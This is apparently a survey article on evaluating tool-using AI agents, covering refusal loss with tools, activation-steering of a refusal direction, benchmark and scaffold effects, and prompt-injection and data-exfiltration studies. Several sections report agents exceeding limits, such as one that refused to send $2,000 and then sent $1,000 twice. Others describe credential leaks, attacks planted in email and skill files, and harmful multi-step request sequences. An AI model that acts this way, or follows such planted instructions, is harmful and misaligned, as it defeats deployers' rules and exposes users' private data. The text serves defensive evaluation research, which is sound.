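Conditioned divergence leaves out requests that a model went along with in chat but didn't act on when it had tools, and there must have been many of these. Gemma failed to refuse 37% of harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls for only 17% with tools. Mistral and Command R also had lower rates with tools, while Qwen's rate rose from 25% to 54% and Llama's from 24% to 29%. The chat and tool rates are not strictly comparable, since a model that makes no call can still write a harmful answer. They do suggest that a chat score is a poor guide to how a model behaves with tools, and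 that it can overstate or understate the risk.

The comparison also changed the wording of the prompts along with access to tools. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the other versions named the tool to use, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to tool access alone. The tool calls were never carried out, so the results show only what a model would request at a single step. The models tested are also small or old.

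### A refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, x. They averaged these lists over harmful chat prompts and over harmless ones, took the difference between the two averages, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction, r. The refusal signal for any prompt is then

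s = x · r,

measured just before the model produces its first word. A high value means that the model's internal state resembles its usual state on harmful requests. Earlier research had found that removing such a direction stops chat models from refusing.

In four of the five models, the signal was weaker on average when the model had tools, while Llama's hardly changed. A weak signal also predicted unsafe calls. In a random pair of one unsafe run and one safe run, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76 to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

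To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, they replaced its value in each run with tools by the value from the matching chat prompt:

x′ = x + (s_chat − s_tools) r.

If the lost signal were the whole explanation, this should have prevented nearly all the unsafe calls that the model would have refused in chat. It prevented 13% of all unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had only about 40 unsafe calls.

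One likely reason is that the repair changes only one number at one layer, while a model may also represent refusal in other directions, layers or positions. There was also little to restore in Llama. In addition, r may not be a true refusal direction in every model. When Gupta and colleagues removed it, Mistral, Command R and Llama refused less in chat, as expected, but Qwen and Gemma refused more.

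The signal also seems to affect whether a model makes a tool call more than which call it makes. When an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call instead, and 80 to 96% of the calls that remained were unsafe. When the signal was turned up further in Mistral and Llama, the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed about nine in ten calls for harmless requests. Llama's results deserve less weight than the other models' because its rate of unsafe calls before any intervention was 29% in the main results but 45 to 61% in these later experiments.

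### Tools or wording?

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the two changes that Gupta and colleagues made together. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm and changed the surrounding instructions in steps. A system prompt that described the model as an agent, without giving it tools, made little difference. Refusals fell by 6 to 39 percentage points when the models could see the tools but were still asked to answer in ordinary prose. When the instructions told the models to use the tools, the total fall was 16 to 84 points.

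Tool access and prompt wording therefore both affect how often a model refuses, and the size of the effect varies widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 55% when it had tools available, and 10% when told to use them. Gemma 4 12B, a much newer model with almost the same chat score, refused 94%, 87% and 78% under the same conditions. Part of the drop may come from measurement, because a language model judged the chat answers while a fixed check looked for the harmful tool call in the runs with tools.

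Rodríguez and colleagues could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the models' internal states, with or without tools. But adding tools changed how harmful a request had to register in those states before the model refused it. The change was largest for requests that registered as only mildly harmful, which would probably include many of a support assistant's problem requests.

Payments are a good test because an ordinary request can easily break a rule. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares responses to the same payment requests with and without a transfer tool. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. None of the requests were designed to trick the model. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 70B never suggested breaking the rules, but with it, the model broke or tried to break them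 in 63% of the plainest requests and in 12 to 85% of the others, depending on the framing. In one example, the model refused in text to send $2,000 but sent $1,000 twice when it had the tool.

The experiment compares advice with actions, because a model without a transfer tool cannot break a transfer limit. The abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, but the other model, Mistral 7B, gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of text-only runs for some kinds of request. Still, a support assistant whose £50 refund limit exists only in its system prompt could break that limit too.

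### Newer models and contrary results

The effect appears to be smaller in more recent commercial models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests with images, with and without tools for zooming, reading text, labelling objects and running code. Every model refused less often with tools. Failures to refuse rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, while the largest rise among the open-weight models was 12.6 percentage points.

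This study scored written answers, not harmful actions, but it rules out some explanations. The rise in the five commercial models was about 4 points with both minimal and detailed prompts, so it doesn't depend much on the wording. It also didn't depend on what the tools returned, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%). Repeating the user's request just before the final answer made the models refuse more often, which suggests that the harmful request loses influence as more material follows it.

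Refusals learned in text can carry over to tool calls, so the claim in the full title of *Mind the GAP*, that text safety does not transfer to them, is too strong. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained seven small open-weight models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, using no tool calls in the training. In three of them, the share of harmful requests that led to a web-retrieval call then fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still made at least 95% of harmless calls. The other four either lost much of their ability to use the tool or produced broken output. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so this is weak evidence of how often such training works.

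Their experiment also checks whether models still use the tool for legitimate requests, which *Mind the GAP* does not. For the same web page, three commercial models called the tool for 21 to 44% of harmful requests and 93 to 99% of harmless ones, so they were distinguishing between requests rather than avoiding the tool altogether. A score based only on tool calls can miss harmful answers given without the tool. Mistral 7B called the tool for only 8% of harmful requests, but it often answered the rest harmfully from memory, and 67% of its responses were harmful overall. Across the seven open-weight models, about a third of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal.

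Results for the latest models look much better. In *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screens, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol took harmful actions in at most 3.6% of runs. At its low effort setting, Opus 5.5 took no harmful actions and finished nearly every run on both harmful and harmless tasks. But some of the other low rates again reflect inactivity. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol took a harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but it hit the step limit in 95% of the harmful tasks and 75% of the harmless ones, usually after repeatedly cycling through the same few pages.

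## How much do the benchmark and the scaffold change a safety score?

A company choosing a model for its support assistant may compare the published safety scores of several models. The scores are a good basis for the choice only if the models would rank in roughly the same order on another reasonable benchmark, and in the company's own support software instead of the developer's scaffold.

### Do safety benchmarks agree?

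Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on several safety benchmarks, using the benchmarks' official code and scoring. Eighteen models had results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. In R-Judge, a model reads records of other agents' work and labels each as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether a model follows instructions planted in tool results. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes.

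The table shows five of the 18 models, and a higher score is safer in every column. The R-Judge column gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe records and the share of harmless records that the model labels correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 (17th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
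| Nova Lite | 0.79 (2nd) | 0.88 (5th) | 0.76 (5th) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.85 (1st) | 0.76 (12th) | 0.61 (8th) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.59 (15th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral Large | 0.71 (joint 9th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

A different model ranks first on each benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B recognises danger only slightly better than chance and follows most planted instructions, yet it ranks first on AgentHarm. Weakness may be part of the reason, since a model that tries a harmful task and fails looks safe. But weakness alone does not seem to explain the result, because Mistral Nemo did even worse on a test of advanced science questions and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

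Wang and colleagues think the benchmarks disagree because they measure different behaviour, not because they are faulty. Using one score in place of another is therefore a mistake. For an assistant that reads email from strangers, InjecAgent's ranking of models is probably more relevant than AgentHarm's. Some models do fairly well on every benchmark, as Amazon's Nova Lite did here.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* separately compared how four benchmarks ranked 12 models. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks showed no sign of agreement. The paper also describes the field as concentrated in sandboxes that restrict what agents can do. Even if these benchmarks agreed, they might all miss the same risks in a live payment service.

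Comparing only a few models can easily suggest patterns that aren't there. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed to do worse at recognising harmless records (rank correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 would show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

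R-Judge's usual headline figure has a problem of its own. It is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results had a lower F1, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

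F1 also partly measures general knowledge. Its rank correlation with MMLU, a broad exam-style test, was 0.76, compared with only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised. Models with higher MMLU scores also tended to complete more ordinary customer-service tasks (0.60) but do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). These correlations are rough because they come from about 20 models.

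### The same questions in three scaffolds

To measure a scaffold's effect, a tester has to keep the model and the questions the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did this with six models current in February 2026 and 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A third benchmark tests for sycophancy, which here means siding with a user's stated opinions. The fourth checks whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that sound harmful.

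The models answered every question directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 usable results:

- In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, for up to five rounds.
- In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model checks the answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the rest. A final call receives the original question and the workers' answers, and gives the result.

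On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within two points as negligible, and the differences for ReAct and the critic were that small.

Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, which is about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions (100 / 7.3 ≈ 13.7). Doctors use the same calculation for a treatment's side effects and call the result the number needed to harm.

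The figure of 14 depends on the mix of questions. Map-reduce caused one extra failure for every 5 questions on TruthfulQA and every 12 on BBQ, but hardly changed the average for sycophancy. The refusal benchmark score rose by 8.4 points because models refused fewer harmless requests. Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. A deployer whose customers rarely ask about popular misconceptions would need to reweight these results before using them.

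The near-zero result for ReAct applies only to a very limited agent. Its tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and the model used at least one of them in only 24% of runs. An agent with access to a mailbox and a payment service could behave quite differently.

Despite its near-zero average, the critic sharply reduced accuracy on one type of BBQ question. Each question comes with a passage, and when the passage doesn't give the answer, the correct response is "unknown". With the critic, accuracy on these unanswerable questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A support assistant with the same problem would tell customers it wasn't sure about an order even when the record was clear.

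The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts can also change the score. In a follow-up on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied only how sternly the prompts told the model to look for bias. Mild wording changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The sternest wording lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 points in Mistral Large 2.

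Gringras, the study's only author, built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent replication. Leaving Opus out reduces the fall in the safety score under map-reduce to 5.6 points.

### Why splitting the question lowered the score

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark are multiple-choice tests. When a model split a question into parts for workers, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras recorded the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs, half of which started from a question with options, and found options in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. The workers therefore usually answered open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had not received.

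To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and repeated 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions with five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The new prompts also included an instruction to take the options into account, which may explain some of the recovery.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the drop in scores. When models reasoned step by step with the question intact, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points.

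Two scaffolds that are both called "map-reduce" can change a safety score by very different amounts. LangChain, a popular library for building agents, has a map-reduce chain in which each worker call receives the whole question. With DeepSeek on 50 bias questions, this chain scored 4 points below the baseline, while Gringras's own version scored 28 points below. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a deployer should check what each call receives, whatever name the vendor gives the design.

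In Gringras's scaffold, the workers received the system prompt but only part of the question. A different scaffold could give them the whole question but not all of their instructions. A support assistant might then decide on a refund with all the customer's details but without the line that limits refunds to £50.

### Multiple choice or free text?

The lost options led Gringras to test how much format alone matters. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in free text.

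| Test | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The first three rows show the percentage of safe answers, and the last two show the percentage of correct answers. Switching between multiple-choice and free-text formats changed the three safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, far more than ReAct or the critic changed the average. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the free text. But the difference in sycophancy is plausibly real, because a multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering answer as an option.

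The format can also change which model looks best. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model, with 57.1% of its answers independent, compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.6. In free text, Opus 4.6 did better, with 75.0% independent answers compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

Free text raised the safety scores in the format experiment, but losing the answer options seems to have lowered them under map-reduce. These results are compatible because every call in the format experiment received the full question. When Gringras sent the full question to three workers and combined their answers, the totals hardly changed in either format.

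A support assistant replies to customers in free text, so free-text results are probably a better guide to its conversations than multiple-choice results. Choosing an input for a tool that accepts only "approve" or "decline" may be closer to multiple choice.

### How 0.5% of the variance can matter

According to Gringras, the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in the results, and the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The choice of scaffold can still matter to a deployer, and a rough calculation shows why its share is so small. Each result is either safe or unsafe, and about 74% are safe, so the variance of the individual results is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The averages for the four set-ups have a variance of only about 0.0009, a little under half a percent of 0.19. Even a scaffold that causes an extra failure for every 14 questions leaves most answers unchanged, and most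 of the variance comes from differences between questions.

Averaging across models also cancels out opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's share of independent answers from 49.0% to 32.2% but raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average for the five models with usable results changed by only 0.4 points, so a company running Opus 4.6 in such a scaffold could not predict the 16.8-point drop from that figure.

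One possible cause is how much each model copies from the user's self-description when it writes sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions for half of the questions, and Llama 4 did so for a quarter. When Opus mentioned them, 18.7% of its final answers were independent, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the two groups contain different questions, so the comparison suggests this cause but doesn't establish it.

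### What the logs reveal

Some misleading scores come from faults that are visible only in the records of individual runs, like the errors that Kirgis and colleagues found in simulated airline tasks. Gringras discarded 2,000 sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. Gringras also read the answers to a factual test alongside their marks and found that a faulty text-matching rule had created a false 48-point gap.

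Rules for marking refusals can be just as unreliable. An earlier version of the study searched for set phrases to decide whether a model had refused. Compared with a language-model judge, this method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five secondary findings. For example, it marked 39.3% of sub-calls as leaking information, while the judge marked 4.4%.

Unusable answers are another source of error. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 14.7 points when unreadable answers were counted as unsafe and by 10.7 when they were left out. The problem was much worse in Wang and colleagues' InjecAgent results, which count only valid outputs. For one model, only 38.7% of outputs were valid. A deployer should ask how many runs were excluded from any score.

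### Agents that read mail and run code

Gringras measured models' written answers to test questions. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured harmful actions by agents such as OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can read a user's files and email, browse the web and run code. Each of its 120 cases places the agent in one of five simulated offices for a long working conversation. During the conversation, the agent encounters an attack in an email, on a web page or in a skill file, which is a set of instructions that the agent treats as standing procedure.

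On OpenClaw, the attack success rate ranged from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. Wei and colleagues then ran Sonnet on two other scaffolds, NVIDIA's sandboxed NemoClaw and the lightweight Nanobot.

| Scaffold | Skill file | Email | Web page | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

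The paper concludes that the choice of scaffold alone moved the overall rate by 8.6 points. But the results for the two extra scaffolds, NemoClaw and Nanobot, can't come from all 120 cases. The full set has 40 cases of each kind of attack, and no whole number out of 40 gives the reported rates of 33.3%, 58.3% or 20.8%. All the figures fit 24 cases of each kind, which would make the totals 33 out of 72 for NemoClaw and 35 out of 72 for Nanobot. The reported total of 2,520 runs implies 120 cases on every scaffold, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

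If Nanobot's rate does come from 72 cases, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.400 × 0.600 / 120 + 0.486 × 0.514 / 72) = 0.074, or 7.4 points.

The 95% interval is 8.6 ± 1.96 × 7.4, or about −6 to +23 points, so Nanobot could make Sonnet much more vulnerable or slightly less vulnerable. Even with 120 cases on both scaffolds, the interval would include zero. Comparing the same cases on each scaffold might narrow it, but doing so requires results for individual cases.

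The mix of cases could also have changed, since three offices with 24 cases each would make 72. That could matter because agents in the office that ran computer infrastructure were nearly twice as easy to attack as those in the law office. Wei and colleagues also point out that email overtook skill files as the most effective route on Nanobot, but the difference was only three cases. Email succeeded in 15 of 24 cases and skill files in 12 of 24.

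Other details of the set-up had larger effects, though in small samples. In one test with eight cases, the agent leaked all 40 planted secrets when the workspace gave its colleagues' names, as a deployer's real mailbox would, but only 19 when it gave job titles. Wei et al. suggest that the agent trusted an email more when it could match the sender to a known colleague.

### A hardened platform

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives much stronger evidence that a platform can change an agent's safety. The researchers ran 406 attack tasks with five models on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with extra protections. A program checked each run, for example by searching the agent's messages and logs for fake credentials planted beforehand. The table gives the attack success rates.

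| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |

SeClaw cut GPT-5.4's rate by almost 48 points, which can't plausibly be due to chance. The tasks fall into 24 types of attack, and even if each type counted as only one independent trial, the 95% interval for the cut would run from about 23 to 73 points.

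Some of the improvement comes from removing features. OpenClaw and NemoClaw can load plugins, which are code that runs inside the agent's software. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on both platforms, whatever the model, because their code never passes through the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins bundled with skills, so its users can't extend the agent that way. But with GPT-5.4, leaks of credentials through messages, tools and logs also fell from 67.8% to 14.4%, so the missing plugins are only part of the explanation.

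Opus 4.6 had a similar total on OpenClaw and SeClaw, but the success rates of individual types of attack changed a lot. Moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw reduced the success rate of malicious skills and plugins from 54% to 18%. The rate rose from 10% to 32% for attacks through the agent's memory and settings, from 8% to 17% for credential leaks, and from 17% to 23% for instructions planted in documents. A company that never installs outside skills would therefore have found Opus safer on OpenClaw, the unhardened platform.

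Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse on SeClaw in those last three categories. Niu and colleagues attribute this partly to tools that require the model to fill in set fields. The model tended to leave credentials out of notifications it wrote in its own words, but it included them when it had a message field to fill in.

### What carried over

Despite these differences, some comparisons between models were quite stable. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 was the safest of the five models in every simulated office and GPT-5.1 was the most vulnerable. All five ranked in the same order whether the attack arrived by skill file, email or web page. The five models that Niu and colleagues tested also ranked in the same order on OpenClaw and NemoClaw. On OpenClaw, both studies found Anthropic's model the safest, Google's in the middle and OpenAI's the most vulnerable, although they tested different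 versions of these models.

Scores on some tests of similar behaviour were also correlated. Among 19 models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to resist a separate set of harmful requests disguised to get round refusals. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

Sonnet refused to forward credentials or destroy files in every office and for every route of attack, while GPT-5.1 complied about 60% of the time. But the benchmark includes only 15 cases of each kind, so a perfect record is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 18% for each.

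The ranking of the models did change on SeClaw, the hardened platform. GPT-5.4 went from the most vulnerable of the five on OpenClaw to the second safest, one point behind Opus 4.6. A company that had ruled it out because of its OpenClaw score would have rejected one of the two safest models for SeClaw.

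## What changes when integrations and permissions are added?

After the company picks a model and a scaffold, it still has twelve integration and permission settings to turn on or off. Each integration it turns on adds new text to the assistant's context, gives the assistant more tools to choose from, and can combine with the other integrations. Write access also makes mistakes more harmful.

### New text to read

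Developers cannot train a model on the output of every system a deployer might connect. Baek, Noh and colleagues point out in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) that tool outputs vary widely in structure and format, and may contain patterns the model never saw in training. Agents also often have access to more data than a task needs, because they have to search it for the relevant part. For example, a customer database might return forty fields, including a fraud flag, when the customer only asked about a delivery date.

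Connecting the mailbox lets anyone who knows the support address put text in front of the assistant, which strangers could previously reach only through the chat window. In the ClawSafety tests on OpenClaw, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded more than twice as often by email as by web page, so a good score on a simulated website is weak evidence that an assistant will resist attacks by email.

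*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) counted how many publicly available integrations could help steal data. The researchers collected 1,360 Model Context Protocol servers, which offered 12,230 tools, and looked for three capabilities: fetching text that an outsider may have written, reading private data, and sending data out. A language model screened the tool descriptions, and three people checked its labels. The researchers then tried the remaining tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They confirmed at least one capability in 1,062 tools (8.7%), and 370 servers (27.2%) offered at least one such tool.

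Most of the tools the paper calls risky are working as intended, since an email tool has to be able to send email. The 27.2% is therefore the share of servers with these capabilities, not the share that are faulty. It is probably too low, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts or access tokens that were hard to get, and others failed to run.

Only two of the 1,360 servers offered all three capabilities. An attacker can steal data through the others only if the deployer has connected several servers at once, as deployers normally do.

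In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, confirmed 640 servers running on the public internet in July 2026, tested 414 of them, and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Of the servers tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling who may use a service. The share that is dangerously open is probably smaller, because servers can use other access controls, and a server that offers only public information may need none. But if an intruder can alter what a server returns, the altered text goes straight into the context of every agent connected to it.

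### Counting the paths

To steal data through the assistant, an outsider needs somewhere to plant an instruction, a private store for the assistant to read, and a channel for sending the data out. Suppose the company has connected three sources of outside text (the support mailbox, customers' delivery notes and suppliers' web pages), four private stores (customer records, orders, payment history and the staff calendar) and two outgoing channels (email and a messaging tool for couriers). The number of possible paths is

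3 × 4 × 2 = 24.

If the company also lets the assistant post answers on a public help page, the number of paths rises to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. The new channel adds 12 paths because it can combine with every pair of source and store. If each path needs 3,000 clean runs to show that it fails less than 0.1% of the time, testing every path would take 72,000 runs before the change and 108,000 after it.

In the count, each role is a separate system, but a read-write mailbox can fill all three by itself. It receives messages from strangers, holds private messages and can send new ones.

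A review that approves tools one at a time will miss these paths. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a database query tool and a client for GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track projects. The review rejects any tool that can both read sensitive data and communicate externally. Each tool does only one of these things, so both pass. An agent can then copy records from the database into a GitHub project.

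This can happen without an attacker. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks an agent for an executive summary. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. It has permission for every call, but the email contains salary data that should have stayed internal. A leak of this kind needs only a private store and an outgoing channel, so the company has 4 × 2 = 8 such paths, or 12 with the help page.

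Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 adversarial tasks, running each task three times with working tools. Without their defence, restricted data reached a forbidden destination, or helped authorise a forbidden action, in 25% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32% for Claude Opus 4.6, 53% for Qwen 3.5, 54% for GPT-5.1 and 68% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. The lower rates are unlikely to be due to inactivity, because all five models also completed all 26 harmless tasks. But the adversarial tasks included direct theft and code injection, which don't require combining harmless calls, so these figures don't measure the effect of combining calls alone.

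Combining sources can also reveal something that no single source contains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that infers commercially sensitive facts from records, support tickets, messages and code changes, all of which it is allowed to read. The support assistant might work out from supplier emails and the staff calendar that a warehouse is about to close, and tell a customer who asks about next month's delivery times. Four private data stores form 11 different groups of two or more, and adding a fifth store raises that to 26. Restricting each tool separately doesn't prevent these inferences, and the agent is useful partly because it can combine sources.

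### Some paths are much easier than others

Zhao and colleagues also built ten complete paths from popular tools, nine of them by pairing tools from different servers at random. They ran each path ten times. In each run, a user asked Cursor to open a page or message containing planted instructions, and the researchers checked whether private data reached the attacker.

The attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 trials, but individual paths ranged from zero to eight successes out of ten. On the most successful path, the agent fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email. The path that never worked went from a web page to a work-planning board to a tool that creates folders in a record collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent is easier to lead through tools that naturally belong together. If so, a deployer that connects a sensible set of office tools also creates paths that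 are easier to exploit.

With only ten trials per path, even the path that never worked could have a true success rate of up to 26%. Still, a spread this wide would be very unlikely if every path had the same success rate. Multiplying sources, stores and channels therefore gives the number of paths to check, but going from 24 to 36 paths doesn't necessarily raise the risk by half.

### Harmful sequences and one model's attack rates

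The user can be the attacker too. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) studied sequences of requests that each look harmless alone but cause harm together. For example, a user might ask an agent to compress a document to save space, delete the original because a copy exists, and later clear out old archives, which destroys the last copy. They generated 483 cases, mostly in simulated banking, travel and office systems, and tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. The attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average.

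This average is for an attacking program that had full information about the tools and data. The program also made up the earlier part of the conversation, including steps the agent had never taken, and then had up to three attempts at the last step. On 390 of the cases, sending only the last request, once, succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. Most of the success therefore didn't depend on the sequence, and some of the remaining 22 points may come from the extra attempts.

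GPT-4.1 appears in both this study and Zhao and colleagues' work, so its results show how much one model's attack success rate can vary with the setting. Every attack in the second study used a planted web page to try to make the agent read a local file and email it out.

| Where GPT-4.1 ran | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated business systems | User who knows all tools and data, up to three attempts | 93.4% |
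| The same, with a system prompt telling it to weigh harms before acting | The same | 86.7% |
| Real file and browser servers | User who knows only the tool specifications, with a prepared sequence | 35.5% |
| Real file and browser servers | The same user, improvising | 12.5% |
| Codex, a coding agent | Web page with one of three fixed texts | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | The same | 2 of 15 |
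| Cursor | The same | 1 of 15 |
| Cline and Cherry Studio | The same | 0 of 30 |

The attacker's knowledge and preparation account for some of these differences. But the real-server tests used only 32 tasks, which were different from the simulated ones, so the fall from 93.4% to 35.5% has several possible causes. In the last four rows, the attack and the three tools stayed the same and only the software around the model changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model behaves similarly across such programs, but GPT-4.1 on Codex is a clear exception.

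None of the five programs was the safest for every model. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded mostly in the two coding agents that run in a terminal. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded in 9 of 45 trials in the other three programs, but in only 2 of 30 in the terminal agents, so a deployer can't adjust a published injection rate for browsers or coding tools by adding a fixed amount.

Newer models did much better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. But those attempts reused the same three texts, and a determined attacker would rewrite a text that failed. The researchers also let every program run tools without asking for approval, so a deployer that requires a person to confirm each outgoing email would probably see fewer successful thefts.

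### Leaks in ordinary work

Baek and colleagues, from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, tested agents on 12 routine tasks with no attacker. The tasks included welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing public help articles from internal records. Each institute designed six of the tasks, built its own test environment and ran all 12 tasks in it. They tested three unnamed models, with ten runs per task in each environment. Another model played the user and marked each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email disclosed a password.

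A run was fully safe if it met every safety criterion that applied, and fully correct if it met every criterion for doing the job.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Fully safe, Singapore / Korea environment | Fully correct, Singapore / Korea environment | Both, Singapore / Korea environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 52% / 57% | 38% / 42% | 17% / 15% |
| Singapore | B | 100% / 98% | 58% / 35% | 58% / 35% |
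| Singapore | C | 55% / 47% | 50% / 43% | 23% / 27% |
| Korea | A | 46% / 40% | 71% / 70% | 21% / 20% |
| Korea | B | 60% / 53% | 75% / 67% | 36% / 32% |
| Korea | C | 37% / 38% | 65% / 50% | 19% / 18% |

No model was both fully safe and fully correct in more than 58% of runs. Most failed runs broke only one or two rules, and agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every row of the results. But breaking even one rule can cause harm, for instance the rule against publishing a customer's details.

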